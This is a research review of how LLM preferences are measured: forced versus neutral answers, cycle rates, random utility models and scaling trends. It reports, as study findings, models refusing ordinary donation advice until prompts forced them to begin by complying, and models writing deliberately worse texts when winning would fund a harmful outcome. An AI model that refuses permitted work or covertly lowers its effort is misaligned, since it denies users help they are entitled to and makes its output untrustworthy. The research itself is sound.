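The role of reasoning is uncertain. For both Claude models, decisiveness rose when the software changed and did not rise further when reasoning was on. Opus's drop from seven locked dilemmas to four could be chance, and even at maximum effort it wrote out reasoning for only 18% of the prompts. The instructions that software adds may matter more. Adding a generic system prompt for an AI agent shifted Opus's choice probabilities by an average of 17 percentage points. A later model, Claude Opus 5, was locked on at most one of the 18 dilemmas in English, even at effort settings where it never reasoned. In Korean, with different reasoning settings, it was locked on three.

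The results don't show a simple decline in position effects with size either. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than Opus 4.8, was locked on only one dilemma in the original test, while Opus was locked on 11. Haiku was also more decisive than Opus in all three conditions. Mazeika's team says that order effects become rare as models grow, but it infers this from how decisive models are after averaging over the two orders, which can't separate a position effect from indifference. The team has separate answers for each order, so it could count the locked pairs directly.

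## What happens when the choice is no longer forced

Most studies so far make a model pick one of two options and then try to infer from its picks whether it was indifferent. When models can also answer that they have no preference, many do so for at least half of the questions. The forced format therefore produces some preferences that the models would not otherwise express, but it can't produce every kind of coherence.

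### What a forced answer can create

Forced choice guarantees an answer to every pair, which hides both indifference and incomparability. It doesn't guarantee that the answers fit a ranking. Suppose a model settles each pair of n options with a coin flip. There are n! possible rankings and n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the chance that all its answers fit one ranking is

n! / 2^(n(n − 1)/2)

If a model chose at random between every pair of options, the probability of its choices containing no cycles would be 75% for three options, 12% for five, 0.24% for seven and about one in ten million for ten. Forced choice alone therefore can't explain why large models produce so few cycles among hundreds of outcomes.

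However, a model without preferences can still produce a consistent ranking if it always follows the same cue, such as which description sounds more pleasant. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) found such a cue in four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They described someone's preferences and asked questions that the description could not settle. For example, if a person ranks a horse above a kayak and a kayak above $10, we still don't know whether she would rather have the horse alone or the kayak and the $10 together. On almost every such question, all four models favoured the bundle with the best single item, even when it contained only that item and the other bundle contained 20.

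This rule gives a complete and transitive ranking of all bundles, although the description doesn't imply one. The researchers let the models answer freely, but the models rarely mentioned that they were making an assumption. Apparent completeness can therefore come from a model's habit of answering as well as from the question format.

A model can also follow an irrelevant cue when it has been told that there is no preference to report. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, had models choose on behalf of fictional users. In one example, the user likes risk and has no consistent leaning between vivid and muted colours, and the model must choose between a tangerine phone case and a pewter one. They then made the user risk-averse and asked again. This change would make no difference if the model broke ties at random. But across 477 scenarios, such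 changes moved the choice probability by an average of 27 to 64 percentage points in five open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. With a 64-point change, at least one of the two probabilities must be 32 or more points from 50%.

When the team asked about the user's preference directly, the models usually answered correctly that there was none. In 515 of 800 cases on a second set of questions, a model's reports were at least 90% accurate but its choices shifted by more than 15 points. These are preferences that a model attributes to someone else, and its own may behave differently. Still, the experiment shows that forced choices can be systematic even when the prompt rules out a preference.

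### Adding a neutral answer

*Utility Engineering* reports that GPT-4o values lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested whether this result depends on forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another, for all 55 pairs of 11 countries. They presented each pair in both orders and repeated the questions three times at temperature 1.

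One version used a five-point scale from "Strongly prefer Option A" to "Strongly prefer Option B", with "No preference" in the middle. The other version left out the midpoint. With the midpoint available, GPT-4o chose it for every pair, so every country had the same score. Without it, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, as it had in *Utility Engineering*.

This is good evidence that GPT-4o doesn't express a preference between these lives unless it has to, but weaker evidence that it values them equally. OpenAI may have trained it to give an egalitarian answer here, or it may round a slight preference to "No preference". A follow-up could offer two lives in one country against one in the other. GPT-4o should choose the two lives if it values them all equally, so another "No preference" would mean something other than indifference. The study also covers only one model and one type of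 outcome. It averages ratings, whereas Mazeika's team calculated how many lives in one country GPT-4o would trade for lives in another.

The number of points on a scale doesn't always matter this much. Khan's team also had five models judge cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Switching between four-, five- and six-point scales usually changed the ratings, but on five of the six cultural dimensions it had a smaller effect than telling the model to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

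*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models with and without the option of a neutral answer. It compared the models' stated preferences between 16 abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy, with the values they favoured in 3,000 concrete dilemmas. The paper calls the choices in the dilemmas revealed preferences, although they have no consequences. In the forced version, a model had to pick one value or action. In the expanded version, it could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

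With the expanded set of answers, models were neutral in 48% to 100% of the comparisons between abstract values. In the dilemmas, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly still picked a side, Gemma 3 4B answered "Equal Preference" about 70% of the time, and the Mistral models with eight billion parameters were neutral almost every time.

The two neutral answers mean different things. "Depends" is a sensible answer when a model is asked whether truthfulness matters more than privacy, because the answer may vary with the situation. A model could give it for all 120 pairs of values and still have a complete ranking of concrete outcomes. When a dilemma already describes the situation, "Depends" more likely means that the model can't compare the actions or is avoiding the choice.

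Mahajan's team then measured how well the stated and revealed rankings agreed. It also checked whether agreement was higher in more capable models, using the 16 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Agreement between the rankings | Rank correlation of agreement with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varies widely | −0.20 (p = 0.47) |
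| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Higher | 0.58 (p = 0.02) |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 (p = 0.88) |

Letting models be neutral about abstract values raised the correlation between the rankings from about 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. The team attributes this to neutral answers filtering out weak preferences. If so, many of the forced answers about values were close to noise, and the remaining answers reflected something that also affects choices in the dilemmas. The association with capability is less secure, because it appears in only one of the three set-ups, and there the ordinary correlation is 0.42 and not significant.

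The team leaves out neutral answers before it ranks the values. This brings back part of the original problem, because two values are still ranked against each other when the model has declined to compare them. Suppose a model prefers privacy to one other value and is neutral between privacy and the remaining 14. Privacy wins its only decisive comparison, so its win rate is 100%. If truthfulness beats 13 values, loses to one and ties with privacy, its win rate is 93%, so it ranks below privacy. Counting each neutral answer as half a win would instead give truthfulness 90% and privacy 53%.

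Leaving out neutral answers also makes the last row of the table hard to interpret. If a model is neutral in 98% of the dilemmas, only 60 answers remain to rank 16 values. A correlation near zero could then mean that the model's stated and revealed preferences differ, or that there is too little data. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation becomes unreliable in these cases and recommend modelling neutral answers instead of discarding them.

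Models can also overuse a neutral answer. Hosseini and colleagues found that offering "there is not enough information to decide" helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognize unanswerable questions, but it led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose that option even when the answer followed from the description. Ren and colleagues had a similar problem when they added an indifference option. It either left the irrelevant shifts large or, for OLMo-2-32B, reduced the effect of the user's attitude to risk on questions about risk to between 13% and 29% of its original size. Telling the model to take the first option when the user had no preference didn't solve the problem either. The two models tested followed this rule only 62% to 83% of the time.

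A neutral midpoint may not distinguish indifference from incomparability even in people. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, a 2026 study, found no significant difference between how often people moved a slider to its midpoint and how often they clicked "I don't know". This result is inconclusive and doesn't show that people treat the two answers as the same. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare" would let researchers test this.

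Some researchers let the model opt out by including doing nothing as one of the options. The online post *Do LLMs have stable preferences* uses pairwise choices between tasks and an opt-out, fits a Bradley-Terry model, and sets the opt-out's score to zero. A positive score means that the model would rather do the task than opt out. Forced choice between tasks alone can't show this, because a model that likes two tasks and a model that dislikes both may choose between them in the same way. But the model must still pick one option from each pair, so it can't answer that two tasks are equal.

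### Whether 50% is enough to represent indifference

Forced choice is defensible because it is a standard method in economics, and because people and AI systems often have to act when neither option is clearly better. For example, a dispatcher with one ambulance can't answer "no preference". Random utility models, including the Thurstone model that Mazeika's team uses, also represent indifference as a choice probability of 50%, so a neutral answer may seem unnecessary.

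This works if an indifferent model chooses each option half the time after averaging over option order. The phone-case experiment and GPT-4o's answers about countries suggest that this isn't always true, because models can systematically favor one option even when they report no preference. A 50% choice probability can also come from incomparability. This hypothetical example shows what happens when each option improves in turn.

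| Comparison | Indifferent between horse and kayak | Unable to compare them |
|---|---|---|
| Horse over kayak | 50% | 50% |
| Horse plus $10 over horse | 95% | 95% |
| Kayak plus $10 over kayak | 95% | 95% |
| Horse plus $10 over kayak | 95% | 50% |
| Kayak plus $10 over horse | 95% | 50% |

The Thurstone model fits the first column if all the variances are equal. It can't fit the second, even if every option has its own variance. The horse and the kayak must have the same mean utility, because the language model chooses each half the time. If the horse's utility varies more than the kayak's, an advantage that lets the horse plus $10 beat the original horse 95% of the time must let it beat the kayak even more often. If the kayak's utility varies more, the same argument applies to the kayak plus $10. At least one of the last two figures must therefore be 95% or higher.

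A model that draws from several rankings can fit the second column. Half of the rankings would put both horse options above both kayak options, the other half would do the opposite, and nearly all would place an option higher with the extra $10 than without it. So some random utility models can represent incomparability, but not those that give each outcome a single, independently varying utility. The defence of forced choice is therefore sound for a single pair, where both cases give 50%, but it fails when researchers want to predict the effect of improving an option.

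*Incoherent Values?* comes closest to this test, but it improves only one of the two options. Improving each option in turn, in pairs that models call equal, would show what their neutral answers mean.

Researchers also have to decide how to score answers in which a model doesn't choose. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman give each option half a vote whenever they can't read the answer as a choice, so a refusal, a formatting mistake and an explicit "both are equal" all count as evidence of indifference. If a model always refused to compare the lives of people from two religions, the fit would give their lives equal value.

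### Whether the preferences predict other behaviour

If forced choices reflect more than the question format, they should help predict what a model does in other settings. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with open-ended questions. In the largest models, the answer matched the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The strength of this result depends on the number of plausible answers, because a random choice would match half the time with two and a fifth of the time with five. The match suggests that the utilities aren't only a product of choosing between "A" and "B", although a simple association with the outcome could affect answers in both formats.

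Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested several kinds of behaviour. The team, at the UK AI Security Institute, used five frontier models that it doesn't name and 72 possible recipients of donations. It first asked each model which of two recipients it preferred, for all 2,556 pairs. It also had the models rank 36 of the recipients directly. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92. As a control, the models could rank the recipients alphabetically almost perfectly, and the alphabetical order was unrelated to their preferences. (The alphabet is itself an example of a fixed cue that gives a perfect ranking.)

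When a user asked which of two recipients to donate to, the models' recommendations correlated with their stated preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. This is only a mild test, because the question is nearly the same as asking for the preference itself. The models also divided a hypothetical $100,000 among the 36 recipients. This test is more informative, because an indifferent model could give each recipient about $2,778. The amounts correlated with the preference rankings at 0.80 to 0.91, so for these recipients the ranking is not just a result of forced choice.

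The models often declined to give donation advice, citing neutrality or the personal nature of the decision, so the study used prompts that made them begin with a statement of compliance. Without those prompts, the models refused more often for recipients they ranked lower, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83 between the preference ranking and the number of attempts needed to get a valid answer. One model still gave no valid answer after 100 attempts in 37% of cases. Its forced answers to those questions may be consistent, but they don't represent what it would normally do.

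The preferences had little effect on how well the models worked. Slama and colleagues gave them reading-comprehension questions and told them that correct answers would let a user donate to a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one showed some evidence of the opposite, and two showed no significant relationship. For the model with the strongest effect, accuracy ranged only from 88.9% to 89.5%. The team found no significant effect on longer tasks that required tools or hacking skills, but it compared only ten recipients on those tasks and could have missed small effects.

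Zhou and Ackerman tested whether preferred outcomes work as incentives. They told each of seven models that it was competing to write the best essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation, and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's utility ranking. Three other models then compared the texts without seeing the outcomes. The researchers also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the judges could detect changes in quality.

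| Difference between the two prompts | Win rate, ties excluded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcomes made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the appeal for effort improved results in 25. The essay result didn't change when the models could reason first. Wider gaps in utility didn't reliably help either, although the tenth of comparisons with the widest gaps had the highest win rate, at 57.3%. The fitted utilities still rose almost perfectly with the number of lives saved for any one religion, nationality or species.

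The experiment rules out a large average effect, but not one as small as the differences in reading comprehension. The judging panel also reached no verdict on more than half of the main comparisons, which limits how well it could detect subtle changes. The models did write worse texts when winning would fund something harmful. This shows that a model can take the consequence into account, which makes it less likely that the models simply ignored the sponsor. It doesn't show that utilities affect effort, because the researchers chose the harmful outcomes separately from each model's ranking.

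Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices should not count as evidence of motivation. This seems right, but the choices are still coherent. A film critic can rank a hundred films consistently without trying to help the best one win an award. Developers also train models to do good work for every user, so a preferred outcome may not improve that work much. *AI Revealed Preferences* has models choose between tasks they then have to carry out, which tests more directly whether preferences affect choices but doesn't measure effort.

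Telling a model its preferences doesn't reliably make it follow them either. Mahajan's team put each model's stated ranking of the 16 values into its system prompt, then repeated the dilemmas. A few small models followed their rankings more closely, but many others, including all the Claude models, followed theirs less closely.

Economists estimate preferences from short series of choices because these estimates correlate with how people behave in strategic games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that only experiments on humans have established this link, and tests it on models. Every model put a high weight on environmental outcomes in the short series of choices, but the weights estimated from the games were much lower. The models also put less weight on their partner's payoff in the games. Only the weight on inequality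 was similar in both settings, and it was close to zero.

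## Why the measures disagree about scale

Studies of scale apply different measures to different models and define scale differently. But some of the measures would disagree even on the same two models.

Suppose that a small and a large model both rank x over y over z, with the same choice probabilities as in the earlier comparison of cycle rates. The small model picks x over y 60% of the time, y over z 60% and x over z 69.4%. The large model does so 90%, 90% and 99.5% of the time. In a Thurstone model, the gaps between the utilities are the same for both, but the large model's random variation is about a fifth of the small model's.

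| Measure | Small model | Large model | Large model looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from 50% | 0.13 | 0.43 | More coherent |
| Single answers that match the ranking | 63% | 93% | More coherent |
| Chance of a cycle | 22% | 1.4% | More coherent |
| Majorities of 20 answers that the ranking predicts | 86% | Almost 100% | More coherent |
| Weak utility test | Passes | Passes | The same |
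| Random utility test | Passes | Passes | The same |
| High certainty test | Fails | Passes | More coherent |
| Error-incoherence on x against y, if x is right | 60% | 90% | Less coherent |
| Error-incoherence on x against y, if y is right | 40% | 10% | More coherent |

The last two rows differ because error-incoherence on a single two-option question equals the chance of a right answer. The large model's remaining errors therefore look less coherent if it has become surer of the right answer, and more coherent if it has become surer of the wrong one. A falling cycle rate and a rising error-incoherence can thus reflect the same change.

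Two of the ladder measures can also move in opposite directions. Suppose the small model picks a ladder option over a fixed outcome 70% of the time at the bottom step and 90% at the top. With 20 independent answers per step, the measured curve will usually contain a dip, but more than half the time it will also show a significant upward trend. If the random variation falls to a fifth, the win rates start at 99.6% and rise to almost 100%. The curve will then almost never have a dip or a significant trend. Turning reasoning on also made both less common in GPT-5.4, although sampling noise can't be the main cause there because the team used temperature 0.

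By contrast, less noise alone would make the expected utility error larger, because the Thurstone scale measures utility gaps relative to the random variation. If both models treat a coin flip between x and z as no better than z, the error is 0.25 for the small model and 1.28 for the large one. Mazeika and colleagues found that this error falls as MMLU accuracy rises, so this trend is harder to attribute to noise than their other three, unless they first rescaled each model's utilities to the same spread.

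### Differences that noise does not explain

Among real models, Mazeika's team found that more capable ones have more similar utilities, which it calls utility convergence. Sampling error in the weaker models' utilities is unlikely to explain this, because the team collected about 700 answers per outcome. With that many answers, sampling error should lower the correlation with another model's utilities by only a percent or two, even for a model as indecisive as the small one above. So the weaker models probably have different rankings, and don't just follow a shared one less reliably.

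*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* more directly rejects the explanation that choices come from a single ranking plus noise, but its test assumes that the noise is the same for every option. If some options are noisier than others, a single ranking can produce some of the violations the test counts. But it can't produce a cycle in the majority choices, and the paper gives an example of one. In dilemmas about a runaway car, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

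The same paper estimates how many rankings each model seems to draw from. The estimate is 1 if a single ranking carries all the weight, and it rises as the weight spreads over several. Whether it rises or falls between Gemma 3 12B and the newer Gemma 4 31B depends on the subject. It falls from 1.9 to 1.0 on the moral dilemmas but rises from 1.0 to 3.1 when the models judge which of two jokes is funnier.

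### What the main studies found

The table lists the studies that bear most directly on scale.

| Study | Measure | Models | Meaning of "scale" | Direction as scale rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Cycles, decisiveness, utility fit, expected utility property | 18 open, 5 proprietary | MMLU accuracy | More coherent on all four |
| *AI Revealed Preferences* | Cycles, decisiveness | 20 from ten providers | Intelligence Index | More coherent, but cycle trend on work tasks uncertain |
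| Mahajan and colleagues | Agreement between stated and revealed rankings | 16 | Epoch Capabilities Index | Higher in one of three set-ups |
| *Incoherent Values?* | Strict monotonicity | Three versions of GPT-5.4 | Size within a family | Rises, then falls |
| *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* | Transitivity | Two Qwen3, two Llama 3.1 | Parameters within a family | Slightly more coherent |
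| *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Two Qwen3, two Llama 3.1 | Parameters within a family | Less coherent |
| Rupprecht and colleagues | Identical answers after rewording | Nine | Model size | More consistent |
| Tosato and colleagues | Variation when statements change order | 23 open | Parameters | Less variation |
| Qin and colleagues | Sensitivity to formatting | 50 open | Parameters within a series | Less sensitive |
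| Hägele and colleagues | Error-incoherence, easy questions | Qwen3, up to 32B | Parameters within a family | Falls |
| Hägele and colleagues | Error-incoherence, hardest questions | Qwen3, up to 32B | Parameters within a family | Level or rising, but noisy |

No study in the table covers a model released since summer 2026. Even a recent paper may cover only older models. *Do large language models rank moral values?* appeared in November 2026, but its queries ran from late January to mid-April.

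Studies that measure scale with a capability score mostly find that coherence rises with scale, while studies that compare model sizes within a family have more mixed results. The choice of scale measure matters a great deal, but it can't explain all of the disagreement, because sensitivity to formatting also falls as models get larger within a family.

### Size and capability

The model list in *AI Revealed Preferences* shows how much size and capability can diverge. Llama 3.1 8B scores 12 on the Intelligence Index, and Llama 3.3 70B, with almost nine times as many parameters, scores 14. Qwen3.5 27B, less than half the size of the larger Llama, scores 37. Qwen would fall between the two Llamas on a plot against size, but far to the right of both on a plot against capability.

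Position effects also differ along the two axes. More capable models in the study tend to have weaker effects, but the larger Llama has a much stronger effect than the smaller one. On the Quora questions, Llama 3.3 70B favours the first option by 483 Elo points (odds of about 16 to 1), while Llama 3.1 8B favours the second by 71 points (about 1.5 to 1). Strong position effects produce cycles, so someone who compared only these two models might conclude that size makes preferences less coherent. The models also come from different Llama releases, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size.

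Comparisons within a model family avoid many of these differences but cover few models. *Incoherent Values?* includes only three sizes of GPT-5.4, so a single unusual version can reverse the trend.

Its results across families also don't look like a capability trend. Llama 3.1 8B has a strict monotonicity of 60.0%, slightly above the 58.6% of GPT-5.4 with reasoning, although Llama has the lowest Intelligence Index score in *AI Revealed Preferences* and GPT-5.4 with reasoning has the joint highest. Changing the axis therefore can't reconcile the two studies. They measure different things, and a model can produce few cycles among ordinary options but still respond unevenly when one option improves.

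### Changing the capability index

Wang, Lobanova and their co-authors repeated the analysis with six alternatives to the Intelligence Index to check whether their results depend on it. These include ratings from LMArena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer, and accuracy on the science questions in GPQA Diamond. The table shows the ordinary correlations for the Quora questions.

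| Measure of capability | Models | Correlation with cycle rate | Correlation with decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 20 | −0.67 | 0.51 |
| LMArena rating | 20 | −0.70 | 0.76 |
| LMArena rating, adjusted for style | 20 | −0.74 | 0.81 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 16 | −0.79 | 0.78 |
| GPQA Diamond | 15 | −0.82 | 0.84 |
| Release date | 20 | −0.69 | 0.62 |
| Coding Index | 20 | −0.64 | 0.55 |

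Of the 15 rechecked results, 14 keep their direction under all six alternatives to the original index, including all six results about cycles and decisiveness. The exception is how often models choose the shorter version of a creative task, where the correlation is near zero anyway. The original index gives the weakest correlation with decisiveness. The two strongest correlations leave out four or five models, and the difference may come from which ones are missing.

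This is good evidence that the team didn't get its result by picking a convenient benchmark. It is weaker evidence about what causes the trend, because the alternatives mostly rank the models similarly (their rank correlations with the Intelligence Index range from 0.75 to 0.97). None of the alternatives is parameter count, so the check doesn't show whether the trend would hold if models were compared by size instead of capability.

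Release date predicts the cycle rate about as well as the Intelligence Index does, so the cause could be anything that developers have changed over time, such as more reasoning or better chat training. The team declines to identify any of the indices as the cause. Because it ran these checks on all the models, the checks don't address position effects on the work assignments.

### Distillation

Comparing models within a family doesn't isolate the effect of size when developers train the small models to imitate larger ones (distillation), because the small models' answers then depend partly on what the larger models learned. *Incoherent Values?* acknowledges that this makes the causal effect of scale hard to investigate, and conjectures that distillation itself increases coherence.

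Distillation could raise or lower a small model's measured coherence. A model that copies only its teacher's most likely answers might become more decisive than the teacher. One that imitates its teacher badly might keep the general ranking but follow it less reliably.

The same problem affects the Qwen3 comparison by Hägele and colleagues. Alibaba used distillation from larger models to train the versions with up to 14 billion parameters, but not the 32-billion-parameter version. This might help explain why models of different sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence when they reasoned for the same length, though nobody has tested this. The small imitation optimizers in the same paper avoid the problem because the team trained every size on the same paths, but they have no preferences between outcomes of the kind the other studies measure.

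### Reasoning as a hidden difference

The effect of reasoning can look like an effect of scale when the more capable models in a study are also more likely to reason, as in *AI Revealed Preferences*. Nine models in that study always reason before answering, nine never do, and two decide whether to. The Intelligence Index scores reflect these settings, so turning reasoning on would raise a model's score as well as change its choices.

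Fitting a separate line to each group would help separate the two effects. The team did this for tedious work, which models avoid more as capability grows. The trend is clearer among models that always reason (a correlation of 0.83) than among those that never do (0.58, not significant). The team did not fit separate lines for cycles. With nine models in each group, only a strong trend would be detectable, but two similar slopes would still make reasoning a less likely explanation.

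Reasoning can also change how much a model gains from being larger. In Qwen3, accuracy on GPQA rises faster with size when the models reason than when they answer directly. Mazeika and colleagues asked for a single letter, while Hägele's team let Qwen3 reason, so the two studies could find different trends with size even if they used the same models and tasks.

### Easy and hard choices

Preference questions can also be easy, when one option is far better by the model's own standards, or hard, when the two are close. The small model in the first example has the same amount of random variation throughout, but it follows its ranking 60% of the time when the options are adjacent in that ranking and 69% when they are further apart.

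This weakens one argument that *Incoherent Values?* makes. The paper rules out general imprecision because failures are concentrated in subjects such as religion and personal freedom, whereas it says noise would affect all subjects equally. But equal noise produces more dips where the steps of a ladder are close in value to each other, or where the ladder option is close in value to the fixed outcome. To support its argument, the paper would need to compare subjects with similar utility gaps.

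The gains from reasoning could depend on the gaps in the same way. For GPT-5.4 Standard, reasoning raised strict monotonicity from 56% to 90% on life and species but only from 7% to 10% on religion. The team takes this to mean that reasoning reveals structure the model already has. But reasoning might instead remove a similar amount of noise in both subjects, enough to remove the dips on life and species but not on religion. The data include only one ladder on religion, so they can't show which explanation is right.

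The mix of easy and hard choices also varies between studies. Mazeika's software selected pairs that each model had so far rated as similar, so two models may have answered different questions. *AI Revealed Preferences* gave every model the same pairs, each across two categories, and the gaps between the most and least popular categories were large. Its cycle rates should therefore be lower than they would be for close calls, even in the same model.

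On tasks with correct answers, difficulty may even change the direction of a trend, as with error-incoherence in Qwen3.

### Measures near their limits

Scores on several measures are already close to the maximum. Within-ladder accuracy is 90.8% for the three-billion-parameter Ministral and reaches 99.4% for the best configuration. Transitivity in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* ranges from 0.957 to 1.000. These questions may be too easy to distinguish the models, so a flat trend in this range doesn't show that scale has stopped mattering.

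When a measure is near its limit, how large a trend looks also depends on whether one reports absolute or relative change. Transitivity rises from 0.957 in Qwen3 8B to 0.983 in Qwen3 14B. This is a gain of less than three percentage points, but the share of failures falls by 60%, from 4.3% to 1.7%.

Mazeika's and Wang's teams both plot cycle rates on a logarithmic scale, which shows relative change. Suppose a third model has the same ranking as the first two but picks x over y and y over z 99% of the time. Its cycle rate is about 0.01%. On a logarithmic plot, the drop from 1.4% to 0.01% looks almost twice as large as the drop from 22% to 1.4%. Yet the share of single answers that match the ranking rises by only about six percentage points from the second model to the third, compared with 30 from the first to the second.

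Small counts make this worse. Wang's team checked 2,400 sets of three Quora questions per model, so a model with two cycles has a rate of 0.08% and one with 20 has a rate of 0.83%. That difference looks as big on the plot as a difference between 2% and 20%, although it depends on only 18 sets.

Strict monotonicity and the random utility test leave much more room for future models to improve.
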